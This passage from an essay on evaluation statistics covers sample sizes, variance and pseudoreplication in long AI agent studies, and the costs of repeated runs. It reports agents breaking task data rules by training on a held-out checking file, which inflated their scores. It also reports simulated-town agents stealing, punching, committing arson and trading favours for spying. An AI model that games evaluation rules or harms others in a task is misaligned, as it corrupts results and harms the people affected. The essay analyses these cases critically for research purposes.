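Three runs each of models A and B cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided permutation test, however large the gap between them. There are 20 ways to divide the six results equally between the models. In two of these, every result from one model is better than every result from the other, once in A's favor and once in B's. If the models are equivalent, the probability of such a complete separation is therefore 2/20, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10.

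With four runs of each model, there are 70 ways to assign the results to the two models, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. With five runs of each, there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. Even then, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level only if the two sets of results barely overlap. If researchers compare each of A's five results with each of B's, the better model can lose at most 2 of the 25 comparisons.

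Differences in yes-or-no outcomes are even harder to detect. If one model goes bankrupt in three of five runs and another in none of five, the p-value is 0.17. Only four against zero, five against zero or five against one gives a p-value below 0.05.

A t-test can give a p-value below 0.05 when comparing three runs with three others, because it also uses the size of the gap between the two groups. But that p-value depends on the assumption that results follow a bell curve, and six runs are too few to check this.

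Earlier runs of another model help little when a new model has only one run. Even if the new run beats all k earlier runs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/(k + 1), which is below 0.05 only if k is at least 40. Drift between the earlier runs and the new one could also explain the difference.

### What repeated experiments have found

Two recent studies repeated agent experiments often enough to measure how many runs a comparison needs. Both used tasks much shorter than a weeks-long evaluation.

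In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether an American flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agents could rewrite the program and try it up to 40 times, for at most two minutes each. The researchers then tested the final program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. The original program scored 0.7148.

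The main experiment combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. Among runs that followed the rules, the average scores of the six combinations ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, so repeating a combination usually changed the score by more than switching to a different one.

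The researchers then drew every possible set of three runs from their data to see what a smaller study would have concluded. When two scaffolds used the same model, the one with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin flip.

In another experiment, they replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3. They calculated the number of runs needed for each comparison with the formula above, but used 16 instead of 15.7.

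| Comparison | Difference in score | Difference in standard deviations | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller model | 0.0091 | 0.9 | 21 |
| Best against worst scaffold on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Best against worst scaffold on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 0.4 | 113 |

The last two rows are optimistic, because the researchers chose the widest gap after seeing the data. Most other pairs would need more runs. The number of runs needed also depends on which outcome is compared. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage shrank to 0.44 standard deviations, which would take about 82 runs of each model to detect.

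These data also include rare misbehaviour. In 10 of the 312 runs of the main experiment, the agent broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on a file meant only for checking its work. The seven highest scores all came from these runs. At that rate, about 3 percent, a set of five runs would have only a 15 percent chance of including a violation. On GLM-5.3 Flash, the agent broke the rules in 5 of 52 runs with the Hermes scaffold and in none with the pi scaffold. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), even though each scaffold had ten times as many runs as most weeks-long studies.

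The second study, *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), covers more methods and benchmarks. It examined seven methods for improving an agent without retraining its model. Each method rewrites the agent's prompts, notes or scaffold, tests the new version and keeps it if it scores higher. The team ran these methods from start to finish 1,030 times, usually eight times for each combination of method, model and benchmark, and tested each resulting agent repeatedly.

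Zeng and colleagues also collected 171 comparisons from nine papers on such methods. The new method typically beat its closest competitor by 3.4 percentage points, and none of the papers reported a variance estimate. They calculated how many runs of each method would give 80 percent power on the four benchmarks in their own experiments. The three gaps in the table are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the published margins.

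| Benchmark | What the agent does | 1.2-point gap | 3.4-point gap | 6.6-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Edits spreadsheets | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | Answers questions from US Treasury documents | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | Does household tasks in a text-based simulation | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | Solves technical problems on a command line | 181 | 23 | 6 |

When each of the four methods was run only once, the truly best one came first between 51 and 73 percent of the time on the first three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench it came first 33 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

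Neither set of numbers transfers directly to a shop that an agent runs for a month. Each score in the second study is an average over many tasks, unlike the result of a month in one shop, which suggests that weeks-long studies need more runs. But two models may differ much more in a month of business than two scaffolds do in editing a short program, in which case fewer runs would be enough. The number of runs needed still depends on d, which no one can calculate for a weeks-long evaluation without repeating it several times.

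### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

When a small study finds a significant difference between two models, the true difference is probably smaller than the one observed. With five runs of each model, a t-test counts a difference as significant only if it is at least 1.46 times the standard deviation observed in the study. If the true difference is half a standard deviation, the observed difference has to be about three times that size, by chance, to be significant. About 11 percent of such studies find a significant difference, and in a few percent of those the worse model appears better.

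Studies with more runs exaggerate differences less because they can detect the true difference even when chance hasn't inflated it. With 64 runs of each model, the significance threshold is about 0.35 standard deviations, below the true difference of 0.5.

Keeping the best-looking result has the same effect, even without a formal test. Zeng and colleagues showed this on Terminal-Bench by retesting every version of an agent that two of the improvement methods had kept. By the methods' own scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When the team tested each version eight times instead of once, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. At each round, the methods had mostly kept versions that scored well by luck. For the same reason, a company that tries several agents in a shop for a month each and then announces the most profitable one will probably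 see that agent earn less in its second month.

### Too few tasks is a separate problem

More runs cannot make up for a lack of variety in the tasks. The time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrate this. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

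These intervals are wide even though METR makes about 1,000 runs per model, six on each task. The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

Extra runs help little, because many tasks have the same result every time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where another run gives new information.

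The average success rate over T tasks with R runs each has a variance of

V_task/T + V_run/(T × R),

where V_task is how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and V_run is the chance variation between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. As an illustration, take 14 long tasks that split in the same way as GPT-5's, and suppose the model succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. With six runs per task, the standard error of the average success rate is 11.4 percentage points. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 10.9. Raising the number of tasks to 31, still with six runs each, would reduce it to 7.6.

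METR made a change of this size in January 2026, when it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This made the intervals much narrower for recent models, though they remained wide for the strongest ones. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, whose title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so the intervals from early 2026 apply to an older collection.

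A weeks-long evaluation usually consists of a single task. If Andon Labs could repeat its café evaluation a hundred times, it would learn very precisely how well a model runs that café. It would still need to test the model on other businesses to find out whether it could run a bookshop.

Having few tasks adds less uncertainty to a comparison between two models than to a single model's score, provided both models attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard task then lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference between them partly cancels out. METR notes that its intervals for comparisons are somewhat narrower for this reason, but still considers it pointless to ask whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the last.

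### Can a difference be so large that few runs are enough?

Models sometimes differ so much that a small study can detect the difference. By the power formula, one run of each model gives 80 percent power to detect a difference of four standard deviations, provided that the results are normally distributed and the researchers already know the standard deviation.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found such a difference with three runs per scaffold. Companies that serve models can store text they have already processed and reuse the work when an agent sends it again. On one model, the company reused 92 to 98 percent of the text from two of the scaffolds, but only 2 to 11 percent of the text from a third, Claude Code. A permutation test on three runs against three would still give a p-value of 0.10, but the gap is so wide, and the runs on each side vary so little, that blaming chance would be unreasonable.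 A large difference on one model may not extend to others, however. On another model from the same company, Claude Code's share was 96 to 97 percent.

The defence is weaker when the researchers don't know how much results vary between runs. One run of each model gives a difference but no standard deviation to compare it with, so even a very large gap may be ordinary variation between runs. For example, one agent ran the PFDelta benchmark four times, and in four of the six possible pairs of runs, one run achieved about twice the improvement of the other. If the two runs in one of those pairs had come from different models, one model would have seemed twice as good as the other.

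Expensive runs can also produce apparent gains that are only noise. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Each run could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at first seemed to have made progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The first measurements alone were not enough to distinguish the real gains from the noise.

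A large, repeatable difference can also be misleading. Zeng and colleagues investigated the largest reported gains from agent-improvement methods on twelve benchmarks. Many of these gains were between 10 and 40 percentage points, far too large to be luck. But adding a single sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90 percent of the gain. On SpreadsheetBench, the grading program treated any cell containing a formula as empty, so the added sentence told the agent to write plain values instead. After the team repaired such faults across the benchmarks, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

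More runs would not have exposed the fault, since every run would have used the same faulty grader. The same could happen in a simulated shop if one model found a supplier whose prices the simulator had mistakenly set too low. That model would win every run by a wide margin, and a researcher would have to read the logs to find out why.

For weeks-long evaluations, the defence works best for differences in kind, such as when one model goes bankrupt in every run and another never does. Five runs of each model are enough to establish such a difference. The defence does not justify ranking several models that all stay in business, because the differences between them are often no larger than the differences between runs of the same model.

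## Do thousands of logged actions make up for few runs?

Weeks-long studies have few runs but a lot of data from each. For Emergence World, a simulated town, Akkil and colleagues published one run of each of five worlds, with 70,489 logged actions in total. Those actions show in detail what happened in each world, but not how a second world with the same model would have turned out, because all the actions in a world share its history.

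### Five worlds

Each world had ten agents and ran for 15 days. In four worlds, one model ran all ten agents. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, three on Grok 4.1 Fast, two on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two on GPT-5-mini. Every world had the same ten characters with the same jobs. For example, Flora was always the town's resource strategist.

Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Every agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Agents also had tools for punching, stealing and arson. The tool descriptions labeled all three as crimes, but the prompt also listed punching as a way to gain influence, one of the four needs agents had to maintain. At the town hall, agents could change the rules or remove an agent with a 70 percent vote.

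The crime totals in the table come from a blog post by Akkil and colleagues and count completed punches, thefts and arsons.

| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | Agents added 32 articles to the constitution |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | All agents died in about four days |
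| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | All agents died within seven days, without casting a vote |
| All four | 3 of 10 | 352 | Crimes rose steeply, then levelled off |

For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations rather than 352, and the team does not explain the difference.

In their list of limitations, Akkil and colleagues write that they "make no statistical claims about model rankings". The blog post has a similar warning that the findings are not "causal claims about the underlying models". But when they define their crime measure in the paper, they treat a high count under identical rules as evidence of a tendency "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". This leaves out chance, because two Gemini worlds with identical rules could have very different crime totals, and one published run isn't enough to tell how different.

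### Pseudoreplication

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of treating dependent observations as independent. Suppose a researcher fertilises one field, leaves another alone and measures 1,000 plants in each. The measurements give a precise average height for each field, but the fertilised field may have had better soil. Measuring more plants would not rule this out, because the researcher fertilised only one field.

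In Emergence World, the independent unit is the world, because events within a world depended strongly on each other. On the first day of the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora stole Anchor's credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. If Blackbox had not thrown the first punch, some of the later crimes might never have happened. Agents also recruited each other. NDTV's *What Happens When AI Runs Society?* reports that in the mixed world, Flora offered Blackbox an exemption from a tax on inactivity in exchange for spying on two other agents.

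Votes had a similar problem. In the Claude world, 98 percent of 332 votes were in favour, which the team reads as rubber-stamping. But a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had supported it. The 58 proposals averaged just under six votes each, so the other three agents may often have had no chance to object.

### The model, the couple or the town?

In the mixed world, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations (114 and 102 respectively). The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three. The three Grok agents committed ten in total, the two GPT-5-mini agents five, and the two Claude agents three.

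Gemini ran 30 percent of the agents, and those agents committed 92 percent of the violations. A test that treated the 237 violations as independent would all but rule out chance, but two agents committed 216 of them, and repeated violations by the same agent are not independent. A test that counts agents instead can't rule out chance. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and in eight of those pairs both agents run on the same model. If the model made no difference, the two agents with the most violations would therefore share a model about 18 percent of the time.

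Even that calculation assumes that the two agents behaved independently, which they almost certainly didn't. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that Flora and Mira named each other romantic partners, became disillusioned with the town's government and set fire to several buildings. ThePrint places the couple in the mixed world. If one partner drew the other into crime, the town produced one independent case of violence rather than two.

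The Gemini-only world is better evidence about the model, because it was a separate world and its agents committed 683 crimes. Together, the two worlds make it plausible that Gemini 3 Flash has some tendency to commit crimes in this set-up. But the model alone does not determine the outcome. Anchor also ran on Gemini, and its job description encouraged "physical confrontations", yet only 0.6 percent of its actions were violations. The rate was 1.4 percent for Blackbox, which ran on Grok, and 2.0 percent for Horizon, which ran on GPT-5-mini. No one knows how often a mixed town would produce a pair like Flora and Mira.

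The same caution applies to the Claude agents, which committed no crimes in their own world but three violations in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues cite this as an example of normative drift, in which agents adopt the norms of those around them. But one agent, Kade, committed all three violations in a single episode on day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice, and committed no other violation in 4,122 actions. Retaliation explains this at least as well as a change of norms does. Nobody burned down any buildings in the Claude-only world, so its agents never faced the same provocation.

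### Why did Grok's violation rate fall?

Violations made up 4.6 percent of the Grok agents' actions in the Grok-only world but 0.4 percent in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues say the drop is consistent with the agents learning restraint from a "low-violation majority."

The fall in the Grok agents' violation rate comes from comparing one Grok-only world with one mixed world, which gives no estimate of how much worlds of each kind vary. In the mixed world, the Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. In the Grok-only world, 183 crimes at a rate of 4.6 percent imply about 4,000 actions. A standard test on those figures gives a probability of less than one in a billion billion that chance alone would produce so large a difference, but the test assumes that every action is independent.

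The two groups of Grok agents differed in other ways. Grok ran all ten characters in its own world but only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed one. Gemini ran Flora and Anchor in the mixed world, two of the characters that had started fighting on the first day of the Grok world. Blackbox committed nine of the ten violations, so the mixed-world rate mostly reflects one agent's behavior. The Grok-only rate covers just the four days or so before everyone died. If one early fight set off the chain of revenge there, a second Grok-only town might have been much calmer.

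The team argues that models matter more than jobs. Kade's violation rate was 0.07 percent running on Claude in the mixed world and 3.6 percent running on Grok in the Grok-only world. But Kade also had different neighbours in the two worlds, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the town either.

The description of the neighbours changes within the paper as well. When Akkil and colleagues praise the two Claude agents for keeping up their research in the mixed world, they write that the pair lived among a "high-violation majority". The other description, "low-violation", is correct by headcount, since eight of the ten agents committed only 21 violations between them. If the same neighbours can be described as either peaceful or violent, an explanation based on their influence will fit almost any result. To test whether neighbours restrain Grok agents,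 researchers would need to run the same three characters on Grok in several Grok-only towns and several mixed ones.

### How much information dependent observations carry

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. Suppose a study has m observations from one group, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

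(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the actual variance to the variance with independent observations. Dividing m by it gives the effective sample size. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 1.8, so ten agents in one town would provide slightly less information than two agents in separate towns.

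The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, because measuring it would require several towns. But the formula shows why adding agents or actions helps so little. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand agents would provide no more information than two independent ones. Even tiny correlations matter when m is large. The five worlds averaged about 14,000 actions each, and if any two actions in a world had a correlation of 0.01, those 14,000 would provide about as much information as 99 independent ones.

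Days in a run need a different formula, because yesterday usually resembles today more than last week does. If consecutive days have correlation ρ, days two apart have ρ², and so on, a long series of T days is worth roughly

T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent days. With ρ = 0.8, another illustrative value, 15 days are worth about 1.7.

The true correlation may be lower. Akkil and colleagues published daily totals of violations flagged by a separate language model that labelled every action. These totals include failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes. For the Gemini world they cover 17 dates, and the correlation between consecutive days' counts is about 0.17. That would make the 17 days worth about 12 independent ones. However, 17 days give only a very rough estimate, and short series tend to understate the correlation.

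Even 12 independent days from one run would provide less evidence than 12 independent runs. A correlation calculated within one run compares each day with that run's average, so it misses anything that raised or lowered every day's count. If a feud in the first hours made the whole Gemini run more violent, the daily counts could look almost independent of each other and still all be higher than in a typical Gemini run.

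### What a long record does show

Long records are best at showing the timing and order of events. The log shows that the fires came before Kade's thefts and that Kade mentioned the fires when it threatened Flora. Without the log, Kade would look like a peaceful agent that turned to crime. The log cannot prove that Kade would have left Flora alone without the fires, but it does rule out that Kade started the conflict.

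A run's log can also weaken an explanation of its results. Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the town had developed some restraint. In the blog post, they write that the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation. Counting crimes per surviving agent per day would help distinguish these explanations.

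Binksmith makes a similar case for the AI Village in Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve*, comparing the Village to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can enter and study. An anthropologist who spends a year in one village can learn how its disputes begin and end, but would need to visit other villages before calling those disputes typical.

Belinda Chiera, an AI researcher at Adelaide University, told Live Science that open-ended environments can make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs cleanly. Adrian Kosowski of Pathway AI warned about "overinterpreting single runs". He thinks long tests are valuable for revealing how small errors grow into large changes in behaviour, but that they become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain those changes. Researchers can disturb an existing run without starting a new one.

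### Experiments within a run

Psychologists and teachers have long used single-case designs, in which they measure the same behaviour repeatedly in one patient or pupil, change something and see what happens. The same methods work on a single agent run.

In an interrupted time series, the researcher records an outcome many times before and after a change. A simple model for an outcome y on day t, with a change on day t₀, is

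y = a + bt + cD + d(t − t₀)D + error,

where D is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the trend before the change, c is the immediate jump and d is the change in the trend. Including b matters because crimes that were already falling would probably have kept falling anyway.

Emergence World has the tools for such a study, because its operators can stage a phishing attack, a sudden resource shortage or an infrastructure failure and record how the town responds. The main weakness is that another event, such as a death or an important vote, may happen on the same day. A second, similar town with no staged event would help to separate the effects of the two events.

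In a reversal design, the researcher introduces a change, withdraws it and introduces it again, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the results. If thefts fall each time a warning appears on the town's billboard and rise each time it disappears, an unrelated event is unlikely to be the cause.

Reversal works only if the behaviour can return to its earlier state, and an agent's memory often prevents this. Suppose a town has ten thefts a day without the warning and four with it. If the agents have copied the warning into their notes, taking it down may raise thefts only to seven. Comparing the second and third periods would suggest that the warning prevents three thefts a day instead of six. In drug trials, researchers often wait for one treatment to leave the body before starting another. Waiting is less reliable for agents, because written notes do not fade. Emergence World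 agents keep a record of events, a diary and labels for their relationships. They can also write beliefs in a "soul", which their prompt ranks above everything else. Erasing all this would remove the warning's influence, but also much of the history that the study was meant to observe. Some effects, such as agents' deaths in a food shortage, are impossible to reverse.

Choosing the time of a change at random makes its effect easier to separate from other events. Suppose a team wants at least three days on each side of one change in a 15-day run, which leaves ten possible starting days. If it picks one at random and the effect looks largest for exactly that day, the p-value is 1/10. Reaching 0.05 takes 20 possible days, which requires a run of at least 25 days. The team could instead use seven pairs of days and toss a coin to decide which day of each pair has the warning. This gives 128 possible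 schedules and a smallest two-sided p-value of 0.016, but effects carry over more from one period to the next when the periods are shorter.

Thousands of actions help most when researchers randomise something at each event. If an agent running a shop gives too many discounts, for example, the software could remind it of the cost before it answers a randomly chosen half of requests. With 200 requests, this experiment would detect a fall in the share granted from 60 to 40 percent about 80 percent of the time. Randomising balances persuasive customers and busy days between the two groups, apart from chance differences. But the estimate will be too small if the agent remembers the reminder when the next customer asks. It also applies only to that shop with its particular history, because an agent that had spent weeks giving everyone discounts might react differently from one that had always refused.

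Randomising agents within a town is less reliable. If five of ten agents received a reminder not to steal, the other five would have fewer thefts to avenge and might steal less too. The difference between the groups would understate the reminder's effect.

### Multilevel models

A multilevel model describes data that come in groups within groups. Here actions belong to agents and agents belong to worlds, so a simple version is

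outcome of an action = average for the model + effect of the world + effect of the agent + remaining variation.

A multilevel model estimates the variance at each level, which avoids treating actions by the same agent as independent. It also pulls extreme rates based on little data towards the average. For example, it would treat Horizon's violation rate of 2.0 percent, based on four violations in about 200 actions, as less certain than Mira's 3.1 percent, based on 102 violations.

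Agent Phenomenology's *Observatory* summarises a study that used such a model on 14,490 agents, 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers found that posts telling other agents what to do tended to attract corrective replies. Their model accounted for similarities between grouped comments, which a simple count would have ignored. But all the data came from one network, so they cannot show whether agents on a second Moltbook would behave the same way.

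No multilevel model can estimate the variance between runs from one run per condition. All the Gemini-only data come from a single run, so they combine the model's average with the effect of that run. The total would be 683 crimes if Gemini's true average were 683 and the run were typical, but also if the average were 300 and the run happened to add 383. Logging more actions makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't help separate the two effects. Software may still print an estimate of the variance between runs, but that figure depends on assumptions that the analyst or the program supplied.

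Two runs of each condition would be enough for a first estimate of how much outcomes vary between runs. If outcomes varied equally in all five conditions, the five pairs could be pooled, and the true standard deviation would probably lie between 0.6 and 2.5 times the estimate. Equal variation is doubtful for crime, because a model whose agents almost never commit crimes has little room to vary. It would be better to estimate the variation separately for each condition, using more runs. Akkil and colleagues have already run each configuration several times, so a small table of survivors and crimes in every run would let readers begin to estimate this variation.

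## What does a run cost, and how should a budget be divided?

One run of a simulated business costs between about a hundred and a few thousand dollars, nearly all of it for calls to the model. When an agent deals with real customers, or when experts have to judge its work, people's time usually costs more than the model does. A team with a fixed budget must choose between a few long runs and many short ones. To estimate an average, such as profit per day, twenty runs of nine days can give a more precise result than twelve runs of a month.

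### Paying to read the same text again

Companies that serve language models charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). Agents read far more than they write because the scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. After 200 steps, it has read about 40 million. Until the scaffold starts to trim or condense the conversation, doubling the number of steps quadruples the reading. After that, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

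Caching makes input much cheaper, because the model provider charges less for text it has already processed and stored. In August 2026, according to the cloud services company DoiT (2026), Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5, $25 per million output tokens, and $0.50 per million tokens read from the cache. Writing text to the cache cost 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage and twice the input price for an hour. An agent in a simulation usually takes its next step within seconds, before the cache expires, but if an agent waits all afternoon for a customer, the provider charges full price again. Trimming old messages also breaks the cache, which works only if the new text matches the stored text from the beginning.

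Anthropic and OpenAI also offer half-price processing for requests that can wait. An agent can hardly use this discount, because it needs each answer before it can take its next step, but researchers can use it to have a model read the logs afterwards.

Backlund and Petersson reported that the original Vending-Bench used more than 20 million tokens per run. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, gives 60 to 100 million output tokens per run for Vending-Bench 2. Most of those tokens are probably text that the model rereads, so the $1,500 to $2,500 that a run would cost at Opus 5's output price is probably an overestimate. The simulation charges each agent $100 in simulated money per million output tokens, so 60 million would cost $6,000, and the agent starts with $500. The summary also gives a context limit of 69,000 tokens, and slides from Petersson's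 talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), show about 2,000 turns per run. A model that reads 30,000 to 50,000 tokens at each of 2,000 turns reads 60 to 100 million in total, which matches the reported figure.

Suppose a run uses 80 million tokens, of which the model writes 2 million. On Opus 5, it would cost about $440 without caching, or about $110 if every repeated token came from the cache. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, so an entry would cost between $550 and $2,200, or about $10,000 if all 80 million tokens were output. Anyone planning such a study should do one run first to measure the actual cost.

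### Short tasks and a village

Benchmarks of short tasks are much cheaper per attempt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The runs used 2.5 billion tokens in total, about as many as 31 runs of Vending-Bench 2 at 80 million each. Because short tasks don't depend on each other, the team could spread them over hundreds of rented computers, which cut the time from weeks to hours. More computers would let a team run many shops at once, but they would not shorten a month-long run of one shop.

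Newer models have not made short tasks cheap. In September 2026, an attempt by GPT-6 Astra at all 30 coding tasks in Google's second Android benchmark cost an average of $375.70 and took 7.9 hours, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026). That is about $12.50 per task, nearly seven times the average in the earlier study, though the tasks were different and probably harder.

Binksmith writes that the AI Village costs on the order of $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure, with more than 15 agents running four hours each weekday. That is about 1,300 hours of agent work a month, at a little under $8 an hour. A later version of the same FAQ on the AI Village blog gives the same monthly cost but eight hours each weekday, which would halve the hourly rate. However, that version still gives 20 hours a week elsewhere, so its cost figure may also be out of date.

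*My pitch for the AI Village*, a 2025 appeal for donations, put the cost of running the project continuously at $400,000 a year. The Village then had four agents and could afford to run them for two hours a day. Running continuously, four agents would work a total of about 35,000 hours a year, so the estimate comes to $11 an hour for each agent. The appeal also mentions three full-time staff who maintained the software and added features. If we assume each cost $100,000 a year, the staff would cost two and a half times as much as the Village's current computing.

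### Two papers and a hundred hours of reading

Kirgis and colleagues published enough detail about their research trials to show where the effort in such a study goes. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about whether researchers can describe a language model's personality traits as directions in its weights (the numbers set during training) and control the traits by changing those weights. The other was about creating an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables, such as TabPFN, is becoming less accurate on new data.

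Each question went to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The agent had $3,000 of credit for model calls, credit for renting GPUs, a virtual machine and full web access. It could delegate work to helper agents, check its remaining time and money, and ask for reviews from another agent and three outside AI tools.

Both agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken processors and compiled finished papers, and the original researchers praised their reading of the literature. But they gave up on ideas too quickly. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, on weak evidence, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no such alarm could work better than simpler methods.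 The AI reviewer that the agents consulted rejected every draft, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

The original researchers gave the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on the conference's six-point scale. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed attempts that something is impossible in general.

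The personality agent spent just over a third of its credit and the TabPFN agent about 41 percent. Together, the two main runs cost a little over $2,200 in model calls. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing logs. At $50 an hour, that time would cost more than $5,000, although some of it may have gone to the two pilots and the check with another model. Experts needed additional days for grading, which is why the team could study only two papers.

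Much of the evidence came from the hours of reading. Two failures in two runs are consistent with a success rate of up to 78 percent, by the formula for events that never occur. The logs make such a high rate much less likely, because in them the agents failed in similar ways each time rather than through one unlucky accident. The graders were not blind, and each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been too harsh. But the scores were very low, and the agents' own AI reviewer had also found the papers not good enough. The study is good evidence that this set-up was bad at these two questions, but much weaker evidence about AI research in general.

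For their check, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, nearly 100 hours before the time limit. Most of the money went to trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The same budget therefore produced a six-day run with one model and a two-day run with the other. A study that compares models often can't give them both equal money and equal time, so it has to choose one.

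### The price of 17 runs each

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two models takes about 17 runs of each, or 34 in total. The table shows what model calls would cost for 34 month-long runs at the rates above, counting a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 as one run. The Village rows also include infrastructure costs, while the other rows exclude the cost of machines.

| Type of run | Cost per run | Cost of 34 runs |
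|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 on Opus 5, fully cached | $110 | $3,700 |
| Vending-Bench 2 on Opus 5, no caching | $440 | $15,000 |
| One AI Village agent, four hours each weekday | $670 | $23,000 |
| One research agent on Opus 4.8, at the pace of the two main runs | $5,500 | $187,000 |
| One Village agent running continuously, by the 2025 estimate | $8,300 | $283,000 |
| A whole AI Village of 15 agents | $10,000 | $340,000 |
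| One research agent on GPT-5.6 Sol, at the pace of its run | $42,000 | $1.4 million |

The most expensive study in the table costs almost 400 times as much as the cheapest, so whether a weeks-long evaluation is too expensive to repeat depends on the study. A company or a well-funded university group could easily pay for 34 runs of a simulated shop. Running a whole village 34 times would cost nearly three years of the real Village's current budget. A study of how agents behave as a group would need that many villages, because the agents in one village are not independent.

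These prices exclude human labor. If the hundred hours of log reading covered all five of the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, each run took about 20 hours to read. At that rate, reading 34 runs would take 680 hours, or 17 working weeks for one person. A month-long run produces about five times as much text as a six-day run, so reading 34 month-long runs equally closely could take 3,400 hours.

Calendar time is a separate constraint. One café can host only one manager at a time, so 34 months of trials would have to run one after another and take almost three years. By then, the models under test would be long out of date. Even a study of six-day runs can fall behind. When Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026, they were already planning to repeat the work with newer models.

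### Real money and human supervision

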